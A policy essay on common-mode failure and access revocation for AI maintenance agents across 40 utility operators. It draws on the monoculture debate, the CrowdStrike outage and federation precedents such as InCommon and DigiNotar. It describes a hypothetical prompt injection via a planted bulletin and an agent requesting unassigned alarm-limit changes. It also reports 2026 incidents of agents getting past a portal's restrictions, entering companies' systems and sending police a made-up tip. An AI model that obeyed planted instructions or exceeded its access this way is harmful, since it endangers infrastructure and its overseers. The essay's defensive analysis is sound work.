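### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists argued that the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows was a danger in itself (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They called it a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda could spread quickly because the next computer was very likely to run the same software. Geer and colleagues pointed out that a backup protects against random faults but does little against such an attack if it shares the original's flaw. They proposed that no operating system should make up more than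 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, published the paper. It says the specialists reached their conclusions independently.

Critics objected to the cost. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith argued that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. This is a fair point about one company, but when an airline's fleet is grounded, its passengers can often fly with another airline. If a region's power companies all standardise on the same system and it fails, their customers have no other grid to switch to.

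Bradner (2004) accepted that the danger was real but called the discussion irrelevant, because there were at most about three operating systems to choose from. The table supports part of that objection, since a few products may not be enough. About three years after the 2003 paper, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that businesses were betting the costs of diversity would exceed the returns.

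One critic, Bruce Schneier, had co-written the 2003 paper. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls and settings, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes expertise, so one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less skilled staff maintain. Third, two or three varieties give little protection, and a network with several kinds of component can be attacked through any of them.

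With 40 different products, the chance of at least one failure is 55%, and diversity limits the damage only if an attacker cannot move from the broken gateway to the other 39 operators. If the attacker can, each product is a possible way into the whole group. Operators that want the benefit of varied tools therefore also have to limit other operators' access to their systems.

A workshop for the US Air Force in 2007 sorted the matter out better than most. The Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, includes the workshop report, which divides attacks into three types:

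| Attack exploits | Effect of identical systems | Example for the 40 operators |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the settings | Helps, because experts can prepare one good configuration | A firewall rule that lets in too much |
| A flaw in the software | Hurts, because every copy has the flaw | A bug in a popular gateway |
| Misplaced trust between systems | Diverse systems raise the risk that one compromised machine exposes the rest | A neighbour's hijacked agent |

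The report advised the Air Force to go ahead because its experts believed, without data to confirm it, that mistakes in settings were the most common weakness. To protect against software flaws, they recommended artificial diversity, in which each computer arranges the same program differently in memory. An attack that relies on one arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, likewise concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

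A crash is a good result on an office computer but may not be on a pump controller. The workshop report itself warned that this defence doesn't help where systems have to stay available. For the water utility with one technician, a common gateway with settings prepared by experts is probably still the best choice, since its most likely problem is a bad setting. The large power companies have the staff to run different products, and they could also lose the most generation at once.

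### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike security product caused the kind of simultaneous failure that the monoculture paper had warned about, though no attacker was involved. The product, called a sensor, watches computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of detection rule that was defined with 21 input fields, when the sensor supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they let the 21st field match anything, so the sensor never had to look at it. The 19 July update contained a rule that needed the 21st value, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read past the end of its list.

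Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The effects were broad because many companies that run critical services used CrowdStrike. A product's share of all computers can therefore be a poor guide to the damage it could do, and a regulator would need to know its share of the systems that run critical services. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

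The 50% limit could have reduced the damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the faulty file didn't affect computers running Linux or macOS, so an industry with half its machines on those systems would have kept at least that half running. But the proposed limit covered only operating systems, so an industry could have met it and still used one security product almost everywhere.

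A cheaper remedy is to spread updates over time. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such rules in stages, starting with a small group and continuing only if nothing breaks, and it let customers choose where and when to install them. The maintenance agent's vendor could do the same by updating two operators on Monday, eight on Wednesday and the other 30 a week later. A fault that appeared within a day would hit only two operators, even though all 40 used the same agent. Operators with their own gateways can enforce this delay themselves, which is a solid argument for local control.

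Delaying updates carries a risk, particularly for security tools. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), explains that a sensor with paused updates still works but loses effectiveness over time. An operator that waits a week to install updates lowers its risk from a bad update but is more exposed to new attacks.

The outage is weaker evidence about power grids. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) found that the North American bulk power system remained reliable that year. Perhaps the outage mostly hit office computers rather than operational technology, but NERC's finding is too general to establish that.

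### Different tools, the same AI models

Even if the 40 operators bought 40 different gateways and admitted agents from 25 suppliers, most of those agents might still run on three or four AI models. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper by the advocacy group ARI, a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on, and the models' training data overlaps substantially. The paper cites NIST's warning that such an "algorithmic monoculture" can make systems more likely to fail together.

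If different tools share an AI model, using a variety of them reduces risk much less than the number of brands suggests. Suppose half of each tool's 2% risk comes from a model that all 40 tools use. There is then a 1% chance each year that all 40 fail together, however different they are otherwise. That alone is about 70 times the risk of a shortage with fully independent tools, though still half the risk with one shared tool.

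The power company's gateway avoids this problem because it doesn't use a language model to make decisions. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a controller maker's public bulletin, and the agents at all 40 operators read it and try to change the alarm limits. If every operator has such a gateway, each with an independent 2% chance of letting the command through, the risk returns to the level in the bottom row of the table. If the gateways use the same language model to check whether the command looks safe, they may all make the same mistake as the agents.

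Variety can't make up for poor gateways, however. If each gateway had a 10% chance of letting the command through, losses would exceed the reserve with a chance of about 21% for 40 different gateways, compared with 10% for a single shared product. A failure of the shared product would still cause a larger loss.

Using agents with different models would help too, but Bradner's objection applies again because there are few models to choose from. Overlapping training data may also give different models the same weaknesses. I know of no measurement of how often the leading models fail together on maintenance work, and it would be useful for a shared laboratory to test this.

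The tools people use to access a model can also be a common weak point. ARI describes how an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant extension in July 2025. The extension had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error.

An AI developer's service can also stop, which stops every agent that depends on it. This is much less dangerous than 40 wrong commands, as long as staff can still do the agents' work by hand.

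### The coordination layer as a shared weak point

Operators that keep their own tools still share the formats and signatures they use to communicate. Schneier accepts that some monoculture is necessary, because computers that use different protocols can't communicate. The Air Force workshop report states, "Standards constitute a monoculture," and adds that attackers will study the popular ones for flaws.

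A flaw in the design of OpenID Federation could affect all 40 operators, while a bug in one program that implements it would affect only the operators that run that program. Having several independent implementations would therefore limit how many operators a single bug affects, though many operators would probably download the same free one.

The trust anchor is the more obvious target. A thief with the sector body's signing key could vouch for an invented supplier, and all 40 operators would accept its credentials. The thief's access would then depend on each operator's own rules. At the water utility, an agent from the false supplier could read old alarm histories. At the power company, it would still need an engineer's approval and a trust mark, which the thief might also be able to forge. Under central approval with common access rules, one false entry on the list could give the agent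 the same access at every operator, so local decisions limit the damage from a shared failure.

Operators could also use two trust anchors. Assume that each anchor has a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of a serious outage, and that all these events are independent. If operators accept a signature from either anchor, the chance that a thief can forge one rises to about 2%, but the chance that both anchors have an outage in the same year is only 0.01%. If operators require both signatures, the chance of a forgery falls to 0.01%, but the chance of an outage that blocks new credentials rises to about 2%. An operator could require both signatures for software updates, where a forgery would do the most harm, and accept either one for reading alarm histories.

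## Withdrawing an AI agent's access across many operators

Suppose the maintenance agent installs an approved update on a standby pump at one of the power companies, then requests changes to the alarm limits on six other controllers, a task nobody assigned it. The gateway rejects all six requests, but the agent still has valid credentials there and at the other 39 operators, some of which may have weaker gateways.

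### From the first alarm to the restart

The first company notices because its gateway logs the refusals and alerts the engineer on shift. The vendor and the AI developer have logs too, but they can't easily tell that nobody at the plant wanted the change. The problem would be harder to detect if the agent had misused a permission it had. Ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to a NIST workshop described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

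The engineer then has to decide whether to block the agent. *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion article in FedScoop, describes how such a decision can stall. An analyst spots a stolen login but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the manager responsible for the service first wants to know how that would affect operations. The power company should settle who can approve blocking the agent, and how blocking it would affect operations, before it gives the agent access.

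If the engineer cuts the agent's connection halfway through an update, the controller may not restart, so the gateway might let the update finish and refuse everything after it. Workshop participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several tools and services. The company should therefore cancel the agent's tokens, close its connections and suspend its account.

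The approach determines who may act for the other 39 operators. The right-hand column is based on the strictest common form of the uniform approach, in which one body keeps the list of approved agents.

| Step | Federated approach | Uniform approach with central approval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator, the vendor or the AI developer | The same, and the central body if operators report to it |
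| Decision to block | Each operator for its own site, or the vendor for all sites by no longer issuing credentials | The central body for all sites, by taking the agent off the list |
| Notice | Whoever found the problem, to operators that have asked for warnings | The central body, to every operator in its scope |
| Local action | Each operator chooses its response | Each operator must block the agent |
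| Restoration | Each operator, when the evidence satisfies it | The central body, for all operators at once |

Under the federated approach, the sector body could also expel the vendor from the federation, but that would cut off the vendor's other products.

No US body seems to keep a list of approved AI agents for infrastructure. The CIP standards are uniform, but they let each operator decide whether to block a vendor, so withdrawing an agent's access at 40 operators would still take 40 decisions unless the vendor acted.

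The operators can restart the agent on different days. The first company may want to know why the agent asked for the changes and to see the corrected version do the same job properly. The small water utility, where the agent only reads old alarm histories, could reasonably restore its access sooner.

### The Shared Signals Framework

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one organisation to send another signed security messages about a user, a device or a program. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as a final specification in September 2025. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, call the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. If the vendor is the transmitter and an operator is the receiver, it works like this:

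1. The operator's software fetches the vendor's configuration from a fixed web address.
2. It asks the vendor to create a stream, lists the types of message it wants, and chooses whether the vendor should push messages to it or it will collect them.
3. If the vendor's streams start out empty, the operator also lists the agents it wants to hear about.
4. When something happens to one of those agents, the vendor sends a signed message. The operator's software checks the signature and the sender.
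5. The software then follows the operator's own rules, which can range from making a note to blocking the agent.

An operator that skips the second or third step may receive no messages. The vendor may also pause or delete a stream after a period of inactivity, and receiving pushed messages does not count as activity. A water utility that set up its stream and then left it alone could therefore lose it. Operators can request a test message, and should probably do so on a schedule.

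A companion specification defines the messages. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, list eight types, of which three matter most here:

| Message | What it means | What a gateway could do |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | The agent's session is no longer valid | Close the agent's connections and cancel its tokens |
| Credential change, marked "revoke" | One of the agent's credentials is no longer valid | Refuse that credential |
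| Risk level change | The sender now rates the agent as more or less risky | Limit the agent to reading, or alert an engineer |

The vendor can send the first two messages because it issued the agent's credentials. The first power company saw what the agent did, but it can't revoke a credential it didn't issue. It can only send the third message, which tells the others that it now considers the agent risky. Some software may not support that message, because the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets out the minimum features products need to work together, describes uses for only the first two.

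If all 40 operators subscribed to one another's warnings, they would need 40 × 39 = 1,560 streams. With the sector body as a relay, they would need one stream in each direction per operator, or 80. But anyone who stole the relay's signing key could disconnect the agent from every operator by sending false warnings.

### How long the other operators stay exposed

Short-lived credentials are a second way to end access. The two operators in the earlier example accepted credentials for at most 15 minutes, but suppose here that all 40 accept them for an hour. The agent's software normally renews each credential before it expires, so the one-hour limit helps only if the vendor stops the renewals. Otherwise, the agent can stay connected for months.

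In this example, the first company has blocked the agent and notifies the other 39 operators at time zero. If it notifies them by e-mail, 13 act after one day, 13 after two days and 13 after three. If it sends an automatic message, the operators' gateways act within a minute. The table shows how many of the 39 operators' systems the agent can still enter. In two of the cases shown, ten operators ignore the automatic message. If the vendor keeps renewing the agent's access, those ten act only when somebody telephones them on the third day.

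| Time since notice | E-mail, vendor keeps renewing | Message, all act | Ten ignore it, vendor stops renewing | Ten ignore it, vendor keeps renewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 39 | 0 | up to 10 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 39 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 day | 26 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 days | 13 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total operator-hours | 1,872 | 0.7 | about 5.5 | about 720 |

The first total adds up the hours for which each operator stays open to the agent:

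13 × 24 + 13 × 48 + 13 × 72 = 1,872

In the third case, the ten operators' credentials have between zero and 60 minutes left, an average of half an hour each, or five operator-hours in total. The other 29 operators together add about half an operator-hour.

How soon the vendor stops renewing matters more than the warning message. If the vendor stopped at once and nobody sent a warning, total exposure would be 39 × 0.5 = 19.5 operator-hours, about 1% of the e-mail case. But the vendor may want to investigate first. If that took a day, the ten operators that ignored the message would be exposed for about 10 × 24.5 = 245 operator-hours.

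An hour is still long enough for an agent to handle thousands of requests. Ten-minute credentials would cut the average wait for expiry from 30 minutes to five, but a ten-minute outage at the vendor's issuer could lock the agent out of all 40 operators. An agent can also have access for almost two hours if an operator's authorization server issues a one-hour token in the last minute of a one-hour credential, so the token should never outlast the credential.

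The ten operators may have had good reasons to ignore the message. One might be using the agent to fix a dangerous fault, while another might let it read only copied data, where an hour of exposure does little harm. The framework lets operators decide for themselves. Central approval would remove that choice, although a gateway not connected to the list would still let the agent in.

### Who pays for a wrong block

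Suppose a technician at the first company had asked for the new alarm limits in the maintenance ticket and forgotten to tell the engineer. Then the agent did nothing wrong, but 39 operators have lost a night's maintenance and the vendor has lost fees.

No US statute or published model contract seems to settle who would pay. Under the federated approach, each operator would probably bear its own loss because it chose how to react to the warning. The vendor might claim its fees under each contract and try to recover the rest of its losses from the company that raised the alarm. If companies fear such claims, their lawyers will want to review every warning before it is sent, which could delay it by a day. The federation could prevent this by stating in its membership terms that nobody owes damages for a warning sent in good faith.

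If a central body ordered the block, the operators would have a good defence against claims by the vendor because they had to obey. But US law generally protects federal agencies from claims over discretionary decisions, so the operators and the vendor would probably bear their own losses.

Ignoring a correct warning can also be costly. If the agent damaged a pump at one of the ten operators that ignored the warning, that operator would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the damage. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to cover incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Operators could add terms on mistaken blocks to the same contracts.

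### AI agents that reached outside organisations in 2026

In several real incidents in 2026, victims waited far longer than three days for a warning. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending as part of an internal test. It got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and gained access to non-public files (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

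Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests, but did not e-mail Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agency checked the inbox for that e-mail address only once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about the incident nine days after the e-mail.

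Of the 84 days before the e-mail, about 55 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. OpenAI said it needed the 29 days to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. An automatic message would have saved only the day and a half that the e-mail sat unread. The agency would not have received one anyway, because it had never admitted the agent and so had no reason to subscribe to warnings about it.

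Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, during a security test run by the firm Irregular. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the AI labs in late July. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but the article doesn't say when. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported the case in September. According to Google, the model stopped after identifying the companies as real, and did them no harm.

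TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The executive's tally is over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip that went undetected for 72 days. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim that learned of an incident after 84 days would have six days to save the earliest evidence.

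These incidents show that an AI supplier can be slow to notice a problem and slow to tell the victim. An operator that relied on its vendor to stop renewing credentials could face the same delays. The incidents happened during tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often a commercial maintenance agent would go wrong.

### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

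National Law Review summarises the practices in five stages:

- To prepare, an organisation limits each agent's access, builds ways to stop it quickly, and assumes that it will find gaps in the controls.
- To detect trouble, it monitors the agent at several levels and keeps the monitoring and logs out of the agent's reach.
- In response, it preserves evidence, shuts down the affected runs, pauses similar agents and revokes any credentials the agent obtained.
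- To recover, it rebuilds from versions it has verified, tests that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and checks that the new controls would have caught the incident.
- To report, it notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meets its legal duties, and shares lessons with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The recovery stage would suit the maintenance agent well. Before restoring the agent's access, the first company could replay the six requests and check that its gateway refuses them and alerts the engineer.

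The agencies' definition of a control incident fits less well because it covers only cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted in a maintenance ticket, its action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. The engineer on shift can't know at first which kind of incident it is, and has to block the agent in either case.

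The Mitiga executive mainly complains that the practices address the laboratories but not the organisations that the laboratories' agents break into. No victim was training or testing an agent when it was attacked. The practices advise a laboratory to revoke credentials under its own control, so a victim has to find and cancel the permissions in its own systems. The executive also criticises the list of monitoring layers for omitting identity, such as the tokens a working agent uses to act.

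This criticism is largely fair, although the practices do tell laboratories to notify victims, as TechRadar acknowledges. Notification is voluntary, and the small water utility would get little help in deciding what to do next. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, so its executive has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap. NIST plans separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

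The practices may still gain legal weight. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They advise companies to review the notice and indemnity terms in their contracts with AI developers.

### One incident, several reports

The US incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA would not warn the other 39 operators in time. It allows 72 hours for a report, which is as long as the slowest operators took to act on the e-mail. The company might also not have to report anything. According to National Law Review, a reportable incident must actually jeopardise an information system or its data without lawful authority, and must have substantial effects. Six refused requests would hardly qualify, although the other operators need to know about them.

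The rule is also still under White House review, after CISA missed its target of publishing it in September 2026, as Mondaq notes.

If an agent caused serious damage, a listed company with power plants and a pipeline might have to report it to the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and CISA under a CIP standard, to the Department of Energy on Form OE-417, to TSA, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). CIRCIA would require another report unless an exception applied.

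GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found that 80 of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations contain the same kind of reporting requirement as at least one other. That figure includes reports on security plans and audits, so it doesn't show how many reports a single incident would trigger. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes that only two of the 19 regulations GAO counts under energy require incident reports. Much of the overlap comes from rules written for other sectors or for all companies.

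GAO also convened a panel of six industry representatives in July. A few representatives from financial services described having to report one incident to a credit union regulator within 72 hours, to the SEC within four business days and, under the proposed CIRCIA rule, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours. Each agency defines an incident differently. The two energy representatives came from associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive suppliers, so municipal utilities were not represented. The panel is good evidence that reporting requirements overlap, but weak evidence of how common the overlap is.

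GAO warned that CIRCIA would make the duplication worse unless agencies harmonised their rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In response to such concerns, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The proposed rule has an exception for companies that report to another federal agency, if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The amount of work this saves will depend on how many agencies sign these agreements.

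Electricity incident reporting already offers a small example of how this could work. Companies can use the OE-417 form to submit the reports that the CIP standard requires, so one document can meet two sets of reporting requirements. But few companies have needed it. Ampyx Cyber notes that NERC counted only 16 reports in the standard's first four years, none of which met the definition of a reportable incident.

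## Common minimum rules with local choice: the record of earlier federations

When the first power company warns the other 39 operators about the maintenance agent, it relies on each of them having a contact who reads the message, a log to check and a way to cut the agent off. A common minimum could require every operator to have these three things and leave other security decisions to each operator. Universities, issuers of web certificates and companies that take card payments have worked under similar arrangements for years.

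### University logins

A physicist can use a university account to log in to a data archive at another institution. The university, called the identity provider, checks the password, and the archive, called the service provider, accepts the result. The InCommon federation supports these logins among US research and education organisations, and eduGAIN connects it with about 80 other federations worldwide. Members share a directory of their login servers and services, with keys and contacts, but each chooses its own login software, password rules and network design.

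The arrangement also helps attackers, because one stolen account may open services at several organisations. Until 2018, InCommon's members relied on publishing descriptions of their own practices for partners to read. *Baseline Expectations for Trust in Federation* (Barton, Bieber and colleagues, 2018) explains that this stopped working because a federation of almost 1,000 members had almost as many descriptions, in no standard format and readable only by people. The 40 operators' access records could fail in the same way if most of their rules end up on linked web pages.

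From 2012 InCommon also ran a much stricter scheme, in which a university could earn a Bronze or Silver certificate for its identity management. InCommon expected federal agencies to require these certificates. Members spent thousands of hours on the scheme, but InCommon (2019) counted only six applications for Bronze and one for Silver, and no certified university ever used its certificate for a real login to a federal service. Agencies had few services that needed a certificate, universities found the audits and paperwork too heavy, and each side waited for the other to start.

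The third attempt was a low minimum for everybody, the Baseline Expectations, which entered the membership contract in June 2018. They were broad. A university had to trust its login server enough to use it for its own systems, for example, and had to follow generally accepted security practices. InCommon (2018) could measure only whether members had completed their directory entries with contacts, a logo and a privacy policy. Even so, just 54% of registered systems had complete entries that October. InCommon's e-mails about the gaps had a response rate of about 11%, partly because some of the contact addresses were themselves missing or wrong. InCommon began removing systems in May 2019 and reported full compliance in January 2020. (It has elsewhere dated full compliance to February 2019, which is hard to square with the later removals.)

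A second version made an incident-response framework called Sirtfi compulsory. *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* (Barton, Basney and colleagues, 2015) lists 16 statements that an organisation makes about itself. Among other things, the organisation states that it patches software promptly, can suspend a user's access, keeps logs with accurate times, provides a security contact and answers other members' requests for help. Each organisation decides how thoroughly to do these things and how long to keep its logs.

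The table shows how many systems had declared that they follow Sirtfi. The figures for InCommon come from its *Baseline Expectations Adoption and Reporting Begins* (2021) and *Meet Baseline Expectations 2 Now*, and the others come from eduGAIN (2025).

| Federation | Date | Identity providers | Service providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCommon, as the new rule was introduced | February 2021 | 20% | 11% |
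| InCommon, shortly before removals under the new rule | October 2022 | 98% | 98% |
| UK federation | October 2025 | 5% | 2% |
| All of eduGAIN except InCommon | October 2025 | 15% | 7% |

The rise within InCommon is better evidence than the gap between countries, because it compares largely the same organisations before and after. The low British figures don't prove that British universities handle incidents badly, since many may never have made the declaration. InCommon's 98% also measures declarations, and some of those members may be slow to patch.

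InCommon can enforce the rules because it controls the directory. According to its *Processes to Maintain Baseline Expectations*, InCommon e-mails every contact twice a year, follows up with reminders and telephone calls, and then publicly names an organisation that still does not comply. If the organisation does not fix the problem within 30 days, InCommon removes the system from the directory, and other members stop accepting its logins.

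InCommon used its power to remove systems cautiously. Its *Appendix B* (2022) lists 95 systems that, a month before the planned removals, lacked only the Sirtfi statement. Three belonged to Microsoft, and 19 to a company that had registered a separate system for each customer. InCommon kept all 95 in the directory to avoid interrupting service, but froze their entries until the owners accepted Sirtfi. It planned to remove 33 others, of which 31 were out of use or already being withdrawn by their owners. It removed 30 systems that December, according to *Baseline Expectations 2 Implementation Reaches Important Milestone* (Wu, 2023). The threat of removal probably did more to bring systems into compliance than the removals themselves.

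Some security contacts don't respond promptly when e-mailed. In late 2025 eduGAIN (2025) e-mailed the security contacts of 61 federations and asked them to solve a simple sum. Only 36 did so within a week, the lowest rate in the test's history, although a contact had become mandatory that year. The sum was new and may have put some people off. Almost everyone who answered did so within a day. In a smaller exercise in 2022, Internet2, which runs InCommon, found that most organisations replied within a few hours, but one discovered that it had published the wrong address.

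Other federations are following InCommon. SAFIRE (2025), the South African federation, has required new identity providers to comply with Sirtfi since September 2025. Existing providers that can't comply yet may explain why in writing. eduGAIN has proposed extending the requirement to every system by the end of 2027.

### Web certificates and DigiNotar

A web certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the issuers it accepts. In 2011 the issuers on those lists used the same certificate format, but each ran its own network and checked customers in its own way. Any listed issuer could issue a certificate for any website, so a careless one could endanger Google's users no matter how well Google protected itself.

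Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated the breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, for the Dutch government. An intruder got into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the breach. It had missed one for Google's sites, which an attacker used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. Someone posted that certificate publicly on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar noticed the breach.

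The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar had regular auditors, but according to SANS Internet Storm Center, the Dutch regulator later found that the company had departed from its security standard on quite a few points.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for permanently removing DigiNotar from Firefox's list of trusted certificate issuers: the company had not told Mozilla about the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Earlier that year another issuer, Comodo, had reported a similar breach immediately, and Mozilla blocked only the false certificates. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, at the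 government's request, but dropped the exemption within days, after the government audited the company and withdrew its assurance. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* records that DigiNotar went bankrupt.

Common rules for issuers followed that November, when the CA/Browser Forum, an association of issuers and browser makers, adopted its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011). They cover identity checks on customers, the management and cancellation of certificates, and audits. The CA/Browser Forum (2011) described them as a multiyear effort by more than 50 organisations, so DigiNotar cannot have been the original cause. According to a summary of the forum's *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011), the rules bound nobody until browser makers chose to enforce them. Wilson opened the discussion at Mozilla in January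 2012 with *Updating Mozilla's CA Certificate Policy in regards to CABForum BRs* (2012), and Mozilla later made compliance a condition of staying on its list.

Removing an issuer is harder when many people depend on it. Google took more than a year, in 2017 and 2018, to phase out Chrome's trust in certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers. If all 40 operators relied on one vendor to maintain their controllers, the sector body would have the same difficulty removing that vendor.

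### Payment cards and the customised approach

Companies that store, process or transmit card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The large card companies, which had each run their own security programmes, agreed on it in 2004. It is a uniform but private standard, which card companies enforce through their contracts with banks. The banks can pass fines on to a shop or stop it from taking cards.

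A shop chooses its own tills, firewalls and suppliers, but for most of the standard's history it had to meet each requirement as written. If a technical or business constraint prevented that, it needed a compensating control. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, added a customised approach, which lets a company meet the stated objective of most requirements in its own way, even if it could follow the usual method. For passwords, the usual method is a minimum of 12 characters, and the objective is that nobody can find a password by repeated guessing.

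A few rules allow no alternative. For example, a shop may not keep a card's security code once the bank has authorised the payment, even if the code is encrypted.

The customised approach makes more work for the company and its assessor. The company must describe its control, analyse the risk at least once a year, test the control and keep the evidence. Under the usual method the assessor follows published test steps, but for a customised control the assessor has to devise and document the tests and judge whether the results meet the objective. An assessor who helped design the control is not allowed to assess it. Two competent assessors could well devise different tests, which makes the results harder for outsiders to compare.

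Small shops usually assess themselves with a questionnaire, and they can't use the customised approach unless a qualified assessor does a full assessment. This option therefore mainly benefits large companies. A small water utility would be in much the same position as a small shop.

The standard has not prevented large breaches. The US retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, attackers entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. The maintenance agent's vendor would have similar access to that contractor's.

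### What to share and what to leave local

A reasonable test for including an item in the common rules for AI access is whether other members depend on it and can't supply it themselves. A neighbouring operator can't answer the water utility's telephone or recreate its missing logs, but it doesn't need to know which firewall the utility bought. The table applies this test to the 40 operators, and its time limits are only suggestions.

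| Subject | In the common minimum | Left to each operator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own identity and a credential bound to a key | The login system or gateway that checks it |
| Logging | A record of which agent did what, to which equipment and when, kept for 180 days where the agent can't alter it | The logging product, and any longer period |
| Revocation | The operator can end an agent's access within 15 minutes of deciding to | Whether to end it |
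| Incident contact | A person answers within a day, and members hear within a day of a breach that may affect them | Who answers, whether an employee or a shared service |
| Products | None | All security tools |
| Network layout | An agent admitted by one operator can't reach another operator's equipment | How to prevent it |
| Approval rules | Shared definitions of terms such as "human approval" | Who approves which action, and when |

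Some of these entries go further than Sirtfi, which lets each organisation decide how long to keep its logs. That freedom would be risky here because a warning can arrive late, as when OpenAI warned the Australian agency after 84 days. DigiNotar's experience is the reason for storing logs out of the agent's reach and setting a deadline for warnings. AARC (2025), a European project on access to research infrastructure, also tells members to inform affected parties promptly when they restrict access to protect a service.

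Network layout doesn't belong entirely under common rules or local choice, because an attack can spread from one operator to its neighbours. The common rule for layout sets only the required outcome.

The minimum would have helped when the maintenance agent asked to change alarm limits on six controllers. The other 39 operators could have searched their logs for the same agent and cut it off. But if their contacts were as unreliable as those in eduGAIN's test, where 25 of 61 did not answer, then

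39 × 25/61 ≈ 16

operators would not have responded within a week. The sector body would therefore have to test the contacts regularly.

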